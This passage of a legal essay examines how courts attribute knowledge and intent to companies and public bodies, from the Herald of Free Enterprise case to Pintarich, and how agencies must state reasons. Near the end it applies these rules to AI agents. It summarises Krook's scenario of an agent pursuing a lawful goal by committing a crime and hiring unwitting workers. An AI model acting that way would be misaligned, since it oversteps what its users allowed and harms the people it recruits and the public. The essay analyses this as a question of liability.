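Prosecutors charged the operating company, by then called P&O European Ferries, with manslaughter. The judge accepted that a company could commit that crime. But under the directing-mind rule, the prosecution had to show that at least one person senior enough to count as the company was personally guilty of manslaughter. It could not, and in 1990 the judge directed the jury to acquit the company. In an earlier case about the inquest, Lord Justice Bingham had rejected adding several people's faults together to make the company guilty.

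In 1994, OLL Ltd became the first company to be convicted of manslaughter in England, after four teenagers drowned on a canoeing trip. The company was small, and its managing director was so closely involved in running the activity centre that the jury could convict him personally, and his guilt counted as the company's. In a large organization, similar failures might have involved ten people, none of them a director.

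The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 changed the law on deaths caused by organizations. A jury can now convict an organization without finding one guilty director. It considers whether the organization grossly breached its duty of care and whether the way senior management organized its activities was a substantial part of that breach. Several managers' failures can count together because the test is how badly the organization was run, and the jury does not need to find that the organization knew or intended anything.

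### Whose knowledge was the rule meant to cover?

In *Meridian Global Funds v. Securities Commission* (1995), the chief investment officer of Meridian, a Hong Kong fund manager, used money the firm controlled to buy 49% of a New Zealand company. New Zealand law required anyone with a large stake in a listed company to disclose it as soon as they knew they held it. The investment officer knew about the stake, but the board and managing director did not, and Meridian did not disclose it.

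The Privy Council, a London court that then heard final appeals from New Zealand, held that Meridian knew. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that, for each legal rule, a court should ask whose act or knowledge the rule was meant to count as the company's. The disclosure rule was meant to tell the market quickly who was buying. If only the board's knowledge counted, a company could avoid disclosure by having its board pay as little attention as possible to its investment managers. Lord Hoffmann treated *Lennard's* and *Tesco* as answers to the same question about different statutes.

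He also thought it a mistake to look for the company's real mind behind these rules, because there is no company "as such" to have one. On this view a court can decide what Meridian knew without taking sides between Pettit, who thinks that some groups have minds of their own, and his critics. The approach also makes it harder than the *Tesco* rule does for large companies to escape liability by delegating. But it makes the law less predictable, since a company may not learn until the trial whose knowledge counts, and that is a serious drawback when the penalty is a criminal conviction. The court must also still find someone who knew. In *Meridian* one employee knew everything relevant, and the only question was whether his knowledge counted as the company's.

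### Adding up what employees know

Under the collective knowledge doctrine, a company knows the sum of what its employees separately know. The doctrine's best-known statement is in *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), decided by the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston. Banks had 15 days to report any cash transaction of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer named James McDonough withdrew more than that, each time handing a single teller two to four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and receiving the cash in a single bundle. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

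Failing to report was a crime only if the bank did it wilfully, so the prosecution had to prove that the bank knew of its duty and meant to disobey it. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was "the totality of what all of the employees know" in the course of their work. If employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, the bank knew all three.

The bank objected that a jury could then convict it merely for having a poor communications network. The First Circuit called the instruction "not only proper but necessary", reasoning that large companies divide information into compartments and that a company cannot plead innocence by arguing that no single employee put the information together.

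The prosecution hardly needed the doctrine. A former teller testified that head teller Patricia Murphy knew McDonough's withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to report him because he was "a good customer". Staff also had instructions from the branch manual, an internal memo and an auditor to report multiple transactions that together exceeded the limit. Yet the jury convicted the bank and acquitted Murphy and the other head teller of aiding the offence. The verdicts may show only that the jurors had a reasonable doubt about each teller on the charge she faced, even though they look like a responsibility gap.

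The judge also allowed the jury to infer knowledge from wilful blindness, which means suspecting that something is true and deliberately choosing not to find out. Courts treat this as knowledge because otherwise people could protect themselves by not asking. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court required both a belief that the fact was highly probable and deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Staff at the Bank of New England guessed that McDonough was a bookmaker and suspected him of trying to avoid the reporting rules. An internal investigation concluded that whoever managed the branch must have known that "something strange was going on".

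The judge's related test for the bank as an institution was whether its failure to report resulted from "flagrant organizational indifference". The jurors could consider how the bank had informed its staff of the law, checked that they obeyed it and responded to warnings. On 7 August 1984 law-enforcement officers told the branch that McDonough's withdrawals were reportable. The bank still had time to report his 31 July withdrawal but did not.

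Wilful blindness requires somebody who suspects something and avoids finding out. If three employees each know one harmless-looking fact, none of them has reason to suspect anything. The collective-knowledge instruction covers that case too, so a company can be found guilty on the basis that it knew something nobody in it had reason to suspect.

### Adding facts and adding intent

The D.C. Circuit (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected the doctrine in a fraud case against the contractor SAIC. SAIC advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on what to do with radioactively contaminated material. It had promised to avoid conflicts of interest and disclose any it had, but it also worked for companies with a stake in recycling such material. The government sued under the False Claims Act, which penalizes contractors who knowingly submit false claims for payment. The jury awarded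 nearly $2 million, which the trial court tripled before adding $577,500 in penalties.

The trial judge had told the jurors to combine the employees' knowledge into "one collective pool of information". On that instruction they could have found fraud even if nobody at SAIC knew about both the contract and the conflicting work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to find such conflicts. The D.C. Circuit thought this would allow liability for negligence or an honest mistake, so it set aside the fraud verdict and sent that claim back to the trial court. It accepted that a properly instructed jury could have found against SAIC, because some employees may have known enough by themselves. It left in place the finding that SAIC had broken its contract, since a breach of contract does not depend on what anyone knew.

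The court gave two reasons for not following *Bank of New England*. The first, that intent in that case had depended on specific employees, is doubtful because the trial judge had also let the jury find wilfulness from the bank's indifference as an organization. The second is more persuasive: the False Claims Act already covers a defendant who acts with reckless disregard for the truth or in deliberate ignorance of it. If a contractor's structure prevents it from learning that its claims are false, a jury can ask whether the contractor was reckless to work that way. The collective-knowledge doctrine omits that question, so it treats reckless and careful companies alike.

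Combining employees' knowledge is less objectionable than combining their intentions. Anything a person knows is true, so employees' combined knowledge cannot contradict itself, but beliefs and intentions can conflict, as the benefits officers' findings did. Separate acts of carelessness also do not amount to a plan. In a 1996 case against Air France, the D.C. Circuit said that employees' negligent acts cannot "be combined to create a wrongful corporate intent". A court could therefore accept that a company had all the relevant facts and still require the prosecution to identify someone who meant to break the law.

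Facts and intent are harder to keep apart in fraud cases, because a company can appear to have lied when its statement contradicts its employees' combined knowledge. In a 2009 case against Philip Morris, the D.C. Circuit said it was "dubious" of inferring an intent to defraud from such a contradiction. A lie requires someone who knows the statement is false, and there may have been no such person if the contradiction appears only when an investigator combines what two people knew.

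Courts have faced the same problem when investors sue over misleading statements. They must state facts that strongly suggest scienter, the knowledge or intent that makes a false statement fraudulent. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cahill Gordon Discusses Second Circuit Decision on Corporate Scienter in Securities Fraud* (2020) explains that some federal appeals courts require a strong inference that someone whose intent counts as the company's had scienter. These courts look at the roles of the people connected with the statement, but the investors need not make out a case against any individual defendant.

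In *Jackson v. Abernathy* (2020), an investor sued two companies and some of their executives over statements about a surgical gown. Freshfields' *Second Circuit upholds dismissal heightening the burden for pleading corporate scienter* describes two arguments that the appeals court rejected. The first was that the companies knew what three employees knew, but the court saw nothing connecting those employees with the statements. The second was that senior managers must have been familiar with such an important product, but the court would not assume they knew of a defect just because the product was important.

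In 2008, Judge Richard Posner gave an example of knowledge that an investor could successfully infer without being able to name the person who had it. If General Motors announced that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none, whoever approved the announcement must have known it was false. In this example, one person knew everything necessary, and we don't yet know who it was. The collective-knowledge doctrine, by contrast, can apply even when we know exactly what each employee knew and none of them knew enough.

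### Senior managers

Parliament first dealt with the weaknesses of the directing-mind rule by creating separate offences. A company commits an offence if it fails to prevent an employee or another person acting for it from bribing someone (under a 2010 Act), helping someone evade tax (2017) or committing fraud (2023). It has a defence if its procedures for preventing the crime were good enough.

The 2023 Act also made a company guilty of certain economic crimes if a senior manager committed them while acting within his or her actual or apparent authority. Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* replaced that test with a version that covers every criminal offence in the United Kingdom. It came into force on 29 June 2026. Prosecutors can still use the directing-mind rule instead, according to an article on Mondaq, a site for legal briefings.

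A senior manager is an individual who plays a significant role in managing the whole or a substantial part of an organization's activities, or in deciding how to manage them. Slaughter and May think this could include regional managers and heads of divisions. Mr Clement would probably still not qualify, because he ran one of several hundred Tesco stores, but the regional director above him might.

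The new rule can be harsh on companies, because good procedures are no defence and the crime need not benefit the company. If a senior manager fraudulently moves the company's money into his own account, a court could in principle convict the company of a fraud of which it was the victim. Prosecutors may bring a case only if it is in the public interest, and Slaughter and May list facts that might weigh against one, such as a crime that was never meant to benefit the company. But this leaves the company relying on prosecutors' discretion instead of a defence in law. It is hard to predict how they will use this power. By May 2026 they had brought no cases under the senior-manager test of 2023.

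Section 250 also does little about scattered knowledge, because a senior manager must have committed the offence. If one manager knows half of what makes an invoice false and another knows the other half, neither has knowingly sent a false invoice, so the company hasn't either. The manslaughter prosecution over the ferry would have faced the same obstacle under this section. Some regulators instead give named managers particular duties in advance.

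### Culture and systems

Under Australia's federal Criminal Code of 1995, a court can sometimes find that a company intended an offence, knew of it or was reckless about it without finding one person who had that state of mind. The company must have authorized or permitted the offence, at least tacitly. The prosecution can prove this by showing that the company's culture encouraged, tolerated or led to the offence, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required people to obey the law. The Code defines corporate culture as an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice in the company or in the relevant part of it. If a bank's written policy required reports but its staff made a practice of not reporting good customers, prosecutors could point to that practice.

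The Code has a separate rule for negligence, which lets a court add together the conduct of any number of employees to decide that the company was negligent as a whole, even if no individual was. A rule like this would have suited the *Herald* case better than a search for one guilty director. It also fits the distinction between adding facts and adding intent, because many small lapses can amount to serious negligence without showing that anyone had a purpose.

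Australian prosecutors have rarely relied on the culture provision. A company's culture is hard to prove and hard for the company itself to know in advance. A large firm may have a written policy against bribery, a sales team that laughs at it and an audit team that enforces it. Even if a court focuses on the sales team, a conviction stigmatizes the whole company.

The legal scholar Elise Bant offers a more concrete test, which she calls systems intentionality. She argues that a company shows its intentions through the systems of conduct it adopts and operates. A system is an organized way of achieving something, so on her account we can infer a company's purpose from how its processes work, much as we infer a person's intention from what they do. We can do this even if nobody in the company had the whole system in mind.

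Australia's highest court reasoned similarly in *Productivity Partners v. ACCC* (2024). Captain Cook College sold online courses to students who borrowed the fees from the government. It used to phone new students to check their enrolment and, before they became liable for a fee, withdraw those who had not engaged with the course. In 2015 it dropped both safeguards, although it knew that its recruiters might sign up unsuitable people. Enrolments and revenue rose steeply, and many people owed money for courses they never started. The court upheld the finding that the college had acted unconscionably. The judges could reach that conclusion largely from how the college had changed its system and what it knew about the risks. But unconscionable conduct is a civil wrong that does not require an intent to harm, so the decision gives only limited support to using Bant's theory to prove criminal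 intent.

Systems also have effects that nobody wants. The benefits office's scanner leaves out the carers' box every week and so causes wrong decisions, but that doesn't make missing carers one of the office's purposes. To use Bant's theory fairly, a court needs evidence that separates a system's purpose from its side effects. It can ask whether anyone complained about the scanner, whether the office benefited from the missing pages, and whether it kept scanning the same way after learning of the problem.

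### When AI agents send the invoice

Suppose the benefits office pays a company to run its chain of AI agents. Each month the orchestrator sends an invoice certifying that the agents have checked every form for exemptions. This is false, because the carers' box is on the back of the form and the company's scanner copies only the front. An engineer at the company knows how the scanner works but has never seen the form. The contracts officer who worded the certificate knows where the box is but knows nothing about the scanner. No manager or director knows either fact.

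| Rule | Whose knowledge or intent matters | Did the company know that the certificate was false? |
|---|---|---|
| Directing mind | directors and those with full delegated discretion | no |
| *Meridian* | whoever the law on false invoices was meant to cover | no, because nobody knew both facts |
| Collective knowledge | all employees together | yes |
| False Claims Act, as in the SAIC case | an individual employee, or a company that was reckless or deliberately ignorant | only if it was reckless about whether the checks took place |
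| Section 250 | a senior manager who commits the offence | no |
| Australian culture provision | the company's attitudes and practices | possibly, if it tolerated certificates that nobody verified |
| Systems intentionality | the systems the company operates | possibly, if it kept the certificate after learning of missed exemptions |

Since two employees hold the facts here, the rules apply much as they would in a company without AI. Suppose instead that no human knows either fact. One AI agent has noted in its transcript that each scan contains a single page, and another has opened a blank form and noted the carers' box on the back. The jury instruction in *Bank of New England* concerned employees, and an AI agent is not an employee, so a court would have to decide whether a company knows whatever its AI agents have recorded.

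If the contents of its agents' transcripts count as a company's knowledge, a company with millions of pages of them would "know" far more than its staff could ever read. The D.C. Circuit has already objected to pooling the knowledge of possibly thousands of employees. If the transcripts don't count, a company could reduce what it knows by replacing staff with agents, much as Meridian's board could have avoided knowledge by ignoring its investment managers. Recklessness seems a fairer test for this case. A court could ask whether the company had reason to doubt the certificate and how easily it could have searched the transcripts.

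Even if the orchestrator organized most of the company's work, section 250 would not apply to it. The section defines a senior manager as an "individual", which in British statutes ordinarily means a human being. Lord Reid said in *Tesco* that a company must act through living persons. The Australian Code has a similar limit, since it attributes to a company the conduct of its employees, agents and officers, and software is not legally an "agent".

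A court can also look for the state of mind of whoever wrote the software, as Singapore's Court of Appeal did in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a contract dispute. B2C2 used a trading program on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 a fault at the exchange cut off its supply of market prices, and B2C2's program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the usual rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers were mistaken about the price and B2C2 knew it.

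No human took part in the trades as they happened, so the majority considered what B2C2's programmer knew or believed from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for each ether in case the program could not find enough market prices, but he had not expected anyone to trade at it by mistake. B2C2 won, but Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he believed such a trader would have recognized an obvious error at once.

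The majority's approach suits a program that always gives the same output for the same input, as B2C2's did. The programmer had chosen the fallback price himself, so it made sense to ask why. The trial judge left open whether the law should develop differently for programs that could be said to have a mind of their own. The developer who trained a language model and the staff who wrote its instructions may never have considered the situation in which it acts. In the invoice case, the contracts officer wrote the certificate honestly, so the majority's approach would clear the company even if the agents' transcripts contained many warnings. Lord Mance's test would let a court consider those warnings, but it would also judge the company by what a reasonable person would have concluded, which is closer to negligence than to fraud.

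The law's easiest case is when a human deliberately uses an AI agent to commit a crime. If a senior manager tells the orchestrator to certify forms that nobody has checked, the manager commits the fraud and section 250 makes the company guilty too. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, considers harder cases, such as when a user gives an agent a lawful goal and the agent commits a crime to reach it. The agent might hire people through an online labour platform to do the physical work without telling them what the work is for. Krook argues that these people may lack criminal intent because they do not know they are helping with a crime, and that the agent cannot have criminal intent because the law treats it as software.

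Krook calls the result a responsibility gap, by which he means a harm that no one is responsible for. Braham and van Hees would call that a void. He argues for this gap partly on the grounds that neither developers nor users can predict what an agent will do. This is a good reason to doubt that they intended a particular crime, but a weaker reason to excuse them altogether, since, as Thompson argued about officials, a person can be negligent without having foreseen the exact act. If a company gives an agent a credit card, a goal and no limits, the company may have good reason to expect some kind of trouble.

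Krook's own proposals rely partly on this. Users and the people agents hire would be strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of a guilty state of mind, for risks that are common knowledge. Knowingly bypassing an agent's safeguards would be a separate offence. Developers would be strictly liable for harm to the public and for systemic risks. In a 2025 discussion paper, the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, also raised the possibility of harms for which no one is liable, and mentioned giving some AI systems legal personality as a possible response. Krook finds holding AI agents responsible unsatisfying because an instance that has finished its run has no money to pay a fine, and nobody can punish it.

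Under strict liability, the benefits office could recover its money without showing that anyone at the company knew about the scanner. This allocates the loss fairly, since the company chose to run the agents and earned money from them. Strict liability is harder to defend as a basis for criminal punishment, especially of people an agent hired for an apparently innocent errand. A fraud conviction would also imply that the company deceived the office, although the engineer and the contracts officer each acted honestly on what they knew.

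## How courts require public bodies to state their reasons

A court reviewing a public body's decision can usually ask what reasons the body gave when it decided, and whether those reasons are lawful and fit the evidence. These are called contemporaneous reasons, as opposed to reasons supplied later. They allow a judge to review the decision of a five-member commission or a department with thousands of staff without working out who believed what, whereas a court trying a company for fraud has to decide what the company knew.

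American courts took this approach to federal agencies after trying, in a long dispute over the cost of selling cattle, to find out what the deciding official had done.

### The one who decides must hear

In April 1930 the US Secretary of Agriculture opened an inquiry into what market agencies charged for buying and selling livestock at the Kansas City Stockyards. An examiner took the testimony, an Acting Secretary heard the lawyers' arguments, and in June 1933 the Secretary signed an order lowering the maximum rates. The agencies sued, alleging that the Secretary had not heard or read any of the evidence, had not considered their arguments, and knew about the case only from talking to his staff.

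In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the US Supreme Court considered an order that Congress had allowed the Secretary of Agriculture to make only after a "full hearing". Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear", so the order would be invalid if, as alleged, the Secretary had made it without considering the evidence. Hughes rejected the idea that Congress had given the power to the department as a whole, which would have let one official examine the evidence and another make the findings. Courts treat a Secretary's findings of fact as conclusive because they assume that whoever made them weighed the evidence. Staff could still collect, sift and analyse it for him. The Court did not accept the order's recital of "careful consideration of the entire record" as proof, because that would let an official satisfy the statute "by mere assertion".

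If this rule applied to the benefits office, the manager could not stop a payment based on the officers' sheet alone. She would have to consider the evidence herself, or the officers who had considered it would have to make the order. But the rule came from a statute that required a full hearing, and many official decisions need no hearing.

The dispute reached the Supreme Court three more times. In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the Court held the order void because the agencies had not received a full hearing. By then the district court was holding more than half a million dollars in disputed charges, so the Secretary set rates again for the period from 1933 to 1937. The agencies challenged the new order too, and the district court let them question the Secretary about how he had studied the record and what he had discussed with his subordinates. They emphasized a memo he had disregarded,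 in which one of his own officials argued in their favour.

In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court upheld the new rates and added that the Secretary "should never have been subjected to this examination". Justice Frankfurter reasoned that nobody may cross-examine a judge about how he reached a verdict, because that would destroy judicial responsibility, and that courts owed officials the same respect.

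The rulings of 1936 and 1941 are hard to reconcile. The first requires the Secretary to consider the evidence, but the second bars the people affected from asking him whether he did. Courts normally presume he did unless other evidence, such as his own admission, suggests otherwise. The duty therefore protects the agencies much less than Hughes's opinion implies. Inquiring into the Secretary's state of mind would have been awkward anyway because, as Justice Roberts noted in his 1941 dissent, several people had held the office during the dispute.

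### Judging an order on the grounds the agency gave

In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the Supreme Court reviewed an agency's written grounds for a decision. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, was considering plans to reorganize a utility holding company when the company's officers and directors bought 12,407 of its preferred shares. These shares would have become more than a tenth of the new company's common stock. The SEC found no fraud or concealment, but it required the managers to surrender the shares at cost plus 4% interest, reasoning that judges had long prohibited people in positions of trust from trading in this way.

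The Court disagreed about the precedents, since judges had never forbidden directors to buy their company's stock merely because they were directors. The Commission then argued that its experience of reorganizations, in which managers have unusual power, justified the order. Frankfurter accepted that the Commission might have based an order on that experience, but it had not done so. He wrote that courts must measure its action by what it did, "not by what it might have done".

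His reason was that Congress had entrusted this policy choice to the Commission. If a court upheld the order for a policy reason of its own, the court would be making the policy. Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, points out that courts treat other bodies differently. The Supreme Court regularly upholds statutes on grounds that Congress never stated, and an appeal court may affirm a judgment even if the lower court gave the wrong reasons for it.

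Under the *Chenery* rule, courts also do not have to combine what several people think. When commissioners issue an opinion together, a court reviews the opinion, even if each commissioner privately found a different part of it persuasive. Similarly, a court could treat the three findings on the benefits office's sheet as the office's reasons, although no officer accepts all three. The court would not have to decide whether the office has a mind, or look for a shared intent of the kind that textualists doubt legislatures have.

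Justice Black dissented. He thought the Commission's purpose was already clear and that the Court could make it "use more words" without learning anything new. He also feared that judges would use demands for detailed findings to interfere with policy. When the case returned in 1947, the Supreme Court noted that the Commission had "recast its rationale, and reached the same result". The Commission now explained that managers control when a reorganization plan goes forward, can affect the share price, and may learn early what the Commission thinks. It said this tempts them to encourage the public to sell cheaply, and that investors may suffer even if the managers mean no harm. The Court upheld the order.

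Black was right that the managers would lose anyway. But an opponent could now challenge the second order in a different way, by disputing whether managers had this much influence. The Court said that an agency must state its basis clearly, because a court should not have "to guess at the theory underlying the agency's action". It did not ask whether the same concern had moved the commissioners the first time.

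### Reasons written for the court

Unlike the SEC, which had written an opinion, the Secretary of Transportation gave no reasons when he approved a route for Interstate 40 through Overton Park in Memphis. A statute barred him from approving a federally funded road through a public park unless there was "no feasible and prudent alternative". After opponents of the road sued, the government defended the decision with affidavits prepared for the lawsuit, and the lower courts relied on them.

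In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court dismissed the government's litigation affidavits as "post hoc" rationalizations, meaning reasons constructed after the decision. It told the trial court to review the full record the Secretary of Transportation had when he decided, and to ask whether he had stayed within his authority, considered the relevant factors and avoided any clear error of judgment. If the record did not show this, the trial court could require the officials who took part in the decision to testify.

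This last step was an exception to *Morgan*. Where officials made findings at the time of a decision, a court needs "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" before it may question them. Here there were none, so questioning the officials might be the only way to review the decision. Officials who want to avoid testifying therefore have a reason to record their findings when they decide. The Secretary could also write his findings late, but the trial court would have to view them critically. Justice Black wanted to send the case straight back to the Secretary, because he saw "not one word" to suggest that the Secretary had tried to obey the statute. The road through the park was never built.

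Even a very short explanation can limit what an agency may argue later. The Supreme Court case *Camp v. Pitts* (1973) began when a group applied to open a national bank in Hartsville, South Carolina. The Comptroller of the Currency, who licenses national banks, refused in a brief letter. After reconsidering, he refused again, this time citing a lack of need and listing the deposits of five institutions that already served the area. An appeals court thought his reasons too unclear to review and ordered a trial at which both sides would present evidence afresh.

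The Supreme Court reversed that order. It said a court should concentrate on the record "already in existence", although the Comptroller could supply affidavits or testimony to explain his reasons more fully. He had made clear in his letters that he thought a new bank would be uneconomic, and his decision had to "stand or fall" on that finding. Under this ruling, if the benefits office wrote to the mother that her partner earned too much, its lawyers could explain how the office calculated the wage from the payslips in her file, but they could not defend the decision by arguing that she had broken some other benefits rule.

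A reason can be clear and given on time but still be inadequate. In the 1970s the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration required carmakers to fit passive restraints, meaning airbags or seat belts that work without any action by the occupant. It withdrew the requirement in 1981, before the rule took effect. The agency reasoned that most manufacturers would fit automatic belts that drivers could easily detach, so the rule might do little for safety. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the agency had not given an adequate basis and explanation for the withdrawal, partly because it had not considered requiring airbags alone.

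This time, sending the decision back changed the result. The Secretary of Transportation adopted a new standard that phased in passive restraints in all new cars over four years from September 1986, according to a later Justice Department filing, although manufacturers could still choose detachable belts. Black's complaint about "more words" is too general, because an agency that must write down its reasoning may find it cannot defend its first choice.

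### Which papers belong in the record

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies make decisions, a court reviews "the whole record or those parts of it cited by a party". If an agency held no formal hearing, it usually assembles the record itself after someone sues. The record should contain the studies, data, letters and public comments that the decision-makers considered, directly or through their staff, including any that count against the decision. In the family's case, it would include the application form, the wage figure and the officers' sheet.

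Agencies usually leave drafts, staff recommendations and emails in which officials argue about what to do out of the record. In *Oceana v. Ross* (2019), the D.C. Circuit held that such deliberative papers are not part of the record, so an agency need not list the ones it has left out. A court that judges only the stated reasons has little use for the argument that came before them, and officials may write less frankly if they expect an opponent to read their emails. Challengers reply that the statute requires courts to review the "whole" record, that an agency's own staff are often the best source of evidence against it, and that without a list nobody can tell whether the agency has removed facts along with opinions.

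Gavoor (2018) distinguishes completing a record, which means adding papers that should have been there from the start, from supplementing it, which means adding other material. He regards completing the record as the proper remedy and supplementing it as an improper way to put documents before the court. ELR's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Train*, a summary in the Environmental Law Reporter, describes a case against the Environmental Protection Agency in which an appeals court took a step towards completing the record. The court allowed the plaintiffs limited discovery, a process for obtaining documents and answers from an opponent, to find out whether the agency had withheld papers that belonged in the record.

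Gavoor's distinction is sensible, but it helps a challenger only if she has some idea of what is missing. Suppose an officer emails a colleague, "She ticked the carers' box on the paper form, but I'd stop the payment anyway." The fact that she ticked the box belongs in the record, but the officer's opinion probably does not. If the office withholds the whole email as deliberative, the mother may never learn that an officer had seen the ticked box. The same could happen if the officer had never told anyone about it.

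### A contrived reason and a late one

In March 2018 the Secretary of Commerce, Wilbur Ross, decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department had requested the question to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. After opponents sued, the government added papers to the record. Those papers and other evidence showed that Ross had wanted the question since shortly after he took office, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it before the Justice Department agreed.

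In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court accepted that the evidence allowed a reasonable official to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. But it sent the decision back to the department, by five votes to four, because the reason Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross gave seemed "contrived". Chief Justice Roberts accepted that officials often have unstated reasons as well as stated ones, and that this alone does not invalidate a decision. He also thought the trial judge had ordered the questioning of officials too early, although the documents the government later added to the record justified it. Justice Thomas objected that the Court had never before set aside an agency's decision solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. The government dropped the question that July.

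The ruling shows that a court can reject an official's reasons without knowing much about his motives. The majority concluded that the Justice Department's request did not adequately explain what Ross had done, but it did not decide what his real reason was.

*Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) concerned reasons given too late. In September 2017 the acting Secretary of Homeland Security, Elaine Duke, ended a programme that protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had been brought to the United States as children. Her main stated reason was that the Attorney General considered the programme unlawful. After a judge found this explanation inadequate, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, added policy reasons in a memo in June 2018.

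The Court held that Nielsen could have made a new decision for new reasons. Since she had chosen to defend Duke's decision, she could only elaborate on Duke's reasons. The Court found those reasons inadequate, partly because Duke had not considered how people had come to rely on the programme. Justice Kavanaugh replied that the rule against late reasons exists to stop lawyers from inventing arguments in court, and should not apply to a formal memo from the head of the department. Roberts answered that challengers and courts would otherwise have to deal with reasons that kept changing. Roberts's view fits this case better, since Nielsen had not made the decision that she was explaining. But if she would clearly have made the same decision afresh, Kavanaugh could fairly ask what requiring her to issue a new one achieved.

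English courts are slightly more flexible. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1995), a council refused to house a family and gave its reasons in a letter, as the law required. When the family challenged the refusal, a housing officer swore an affidavit that gave a different reason. The Court of Appeal held that officials may later clarify their reasons, and in exceptional cases correct or add to them, but may not replace them. The court quashed the refusal without having to decide whether the officer was telling the truth about his reasoning.

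Both legal systems therefore give people a rationale that they can test. The mother can dispute each finding, and the office can't change its stated reasons during the appeal. If the findings are true and lawful, and the rules leave the office no choice, it hardly affects her appeal that the manager signed because her branch was behind on its savings target. The office has a justifying reason, and the court will not look for the motivating one without strong evidence of bad faith. This is a reasonable way to decide whether a payment should stop, but it is poorly suited to finding out whether savings targets are distorting the office's work. An auditor investigating that would have to question the staff, which the *Morgan* rule discourages courts from doing.

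### What a minister has to know

Ministers sign, or have others sign for them, far more decisions than they could study, and English law has long allowed this. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the Court of Appeal held that when a suitable official uses a minister's power, the decision counts in law as the minister's own, and the minister must answer for it to Parliament.

The law is less clear about what a minister must know when he does decide something personally. In *Bushell v Secretary of State for the Environment* (1980), objectors at a public inquiry into motorways planned near Birmingham were not allowed to cross-examine officials on the department's method of forecasting traffic. The department later revised the method, and the minister approved the roads on its advice without reopening the inquiry. The House of Lords found no unfairness. Lord Diplock said that the collective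 knowledge and expertise of a department's civil servants should be "treated as the minister's own".

On a broad reading of that remark, a minister would know whatever anyone in the department knew. The government relied on this reading in *R (National Association of Health Stores) v Secretary of State for Health* (2005), a challenge to a ban on the herbal remedy kava-kava. Officials had not told the minister about the views of a leading expert. Lord Justice Sedley rejected the government's reading, saying it would be an embarrassment if a minister could lawfully decide something he knew nothing about because an official knew all about it. The minister must know enough to make an informed choice, although officials can give him a summary. The court upheld the ban because the law did not require him to consider what the officials had left out.

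In the kava-kava case, the government used the reasoning of the collective knowledge doctrine from *Bank of New England* to its own advantage, adding up what officials knew to try to show that the minister had been well informed. The objection to pooling knowledge is stronger in the minister's case, because he is required to consider information so that it might change his mind, and information that only his officials have cannot do that.

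In *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986), Australia's High Court held a minister's decision invalid because he had not considered information in his department's possession. A commissioner had recommended granting land to Aboriginal claimants, but in his report he misjudged the effect on a mining company's uranium deposit. The company wrote to earlier ministers to correct the mistake, but the next minister approved the grant on the basis of a departmental summary that did not mention the letters. The court held that he had to consider the company's corrections because his department had them and they concerned something the statute obliged him to take into account.

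In both countries a minister may rely on a summary, but a serious omission from it can invalidate the decision. An inquirer should therefore compare what the minister received with what the department held. She may find that the official who decided what to leave out had the most influence on the decision.

### A letter with no decision behind it

American courts look for a stated reason and normally presume that an official considered it. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of three judges of Australia's Federal Court held that the statement at issue was not a decision, because no one had reached a conclusion.

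Pintarich owed tax and interest. In December 2014 the tax office sent him a letter stating that he could settle his debt by paying about A$839,000, including estimated interest, by the end of January. He paid, but the tax office then told him he still owed the interest. An official had entered some details into a computer system that produced letters from a template, and had not checked the letter before it went out. The majority held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The official had never concluded that the interest should be waived, so the letter did not bind the tax office.

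Justice Kerr dissented. He thought that the law's idea of a decision had to keep up with how governments now work, since machines increasingly make complex decisions without any human mental process. People who receive an official letter need to be able to rely on it, and they can't tell whether anyone thought about it before it was sent. The High Court declined to hear a further appeal.

The majority's test is attractive because a typing error should not automatically cost the public a large sum, but it puts the risk on the person who knows least about how the office produced the letter. *Deliberation and Automation* (2019), by the legal scholars Yee-Fui Ng and Maria O'Sullivan, criticized the decision partly because it creates uncertainty about automated decisions. Australia's main judicial review statute gives people a right to challenge "decisions", so an agency might argue that a refusal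 produced entirely by computer is not a decision and that nobody can challenge it under that statute.

Parliament can prevent this, and several Australian statutes do so by authorizing an official to use a computer program and treating the program's decision as the official's own. Australia had no general law on automated decisions when a Royal Commission reported in 2023 on Robodebt, a scheme in which the government unlawfully claimed debts from welfare recipients by averaging their incomes. The Commission recommended a consistent legal framework, and the Attorney-General's Department began consulting on one in November 2024.

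The *Pintarich* test gives odd results if the benefits office runs on AI agents. Suppose the orchestrator orders the office to stop the payment, but the letter agent mistakenly tells the mother that the payment will continue. No human reached either conclusion, so under the majority's test neither the order nor the letter is a decision. A statute that treated the orchestrator's order as the director's decision would make it clear to the family that the director must answer for it. The legislature would still have to require reasons separately.

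### Reasons drafted by a language model

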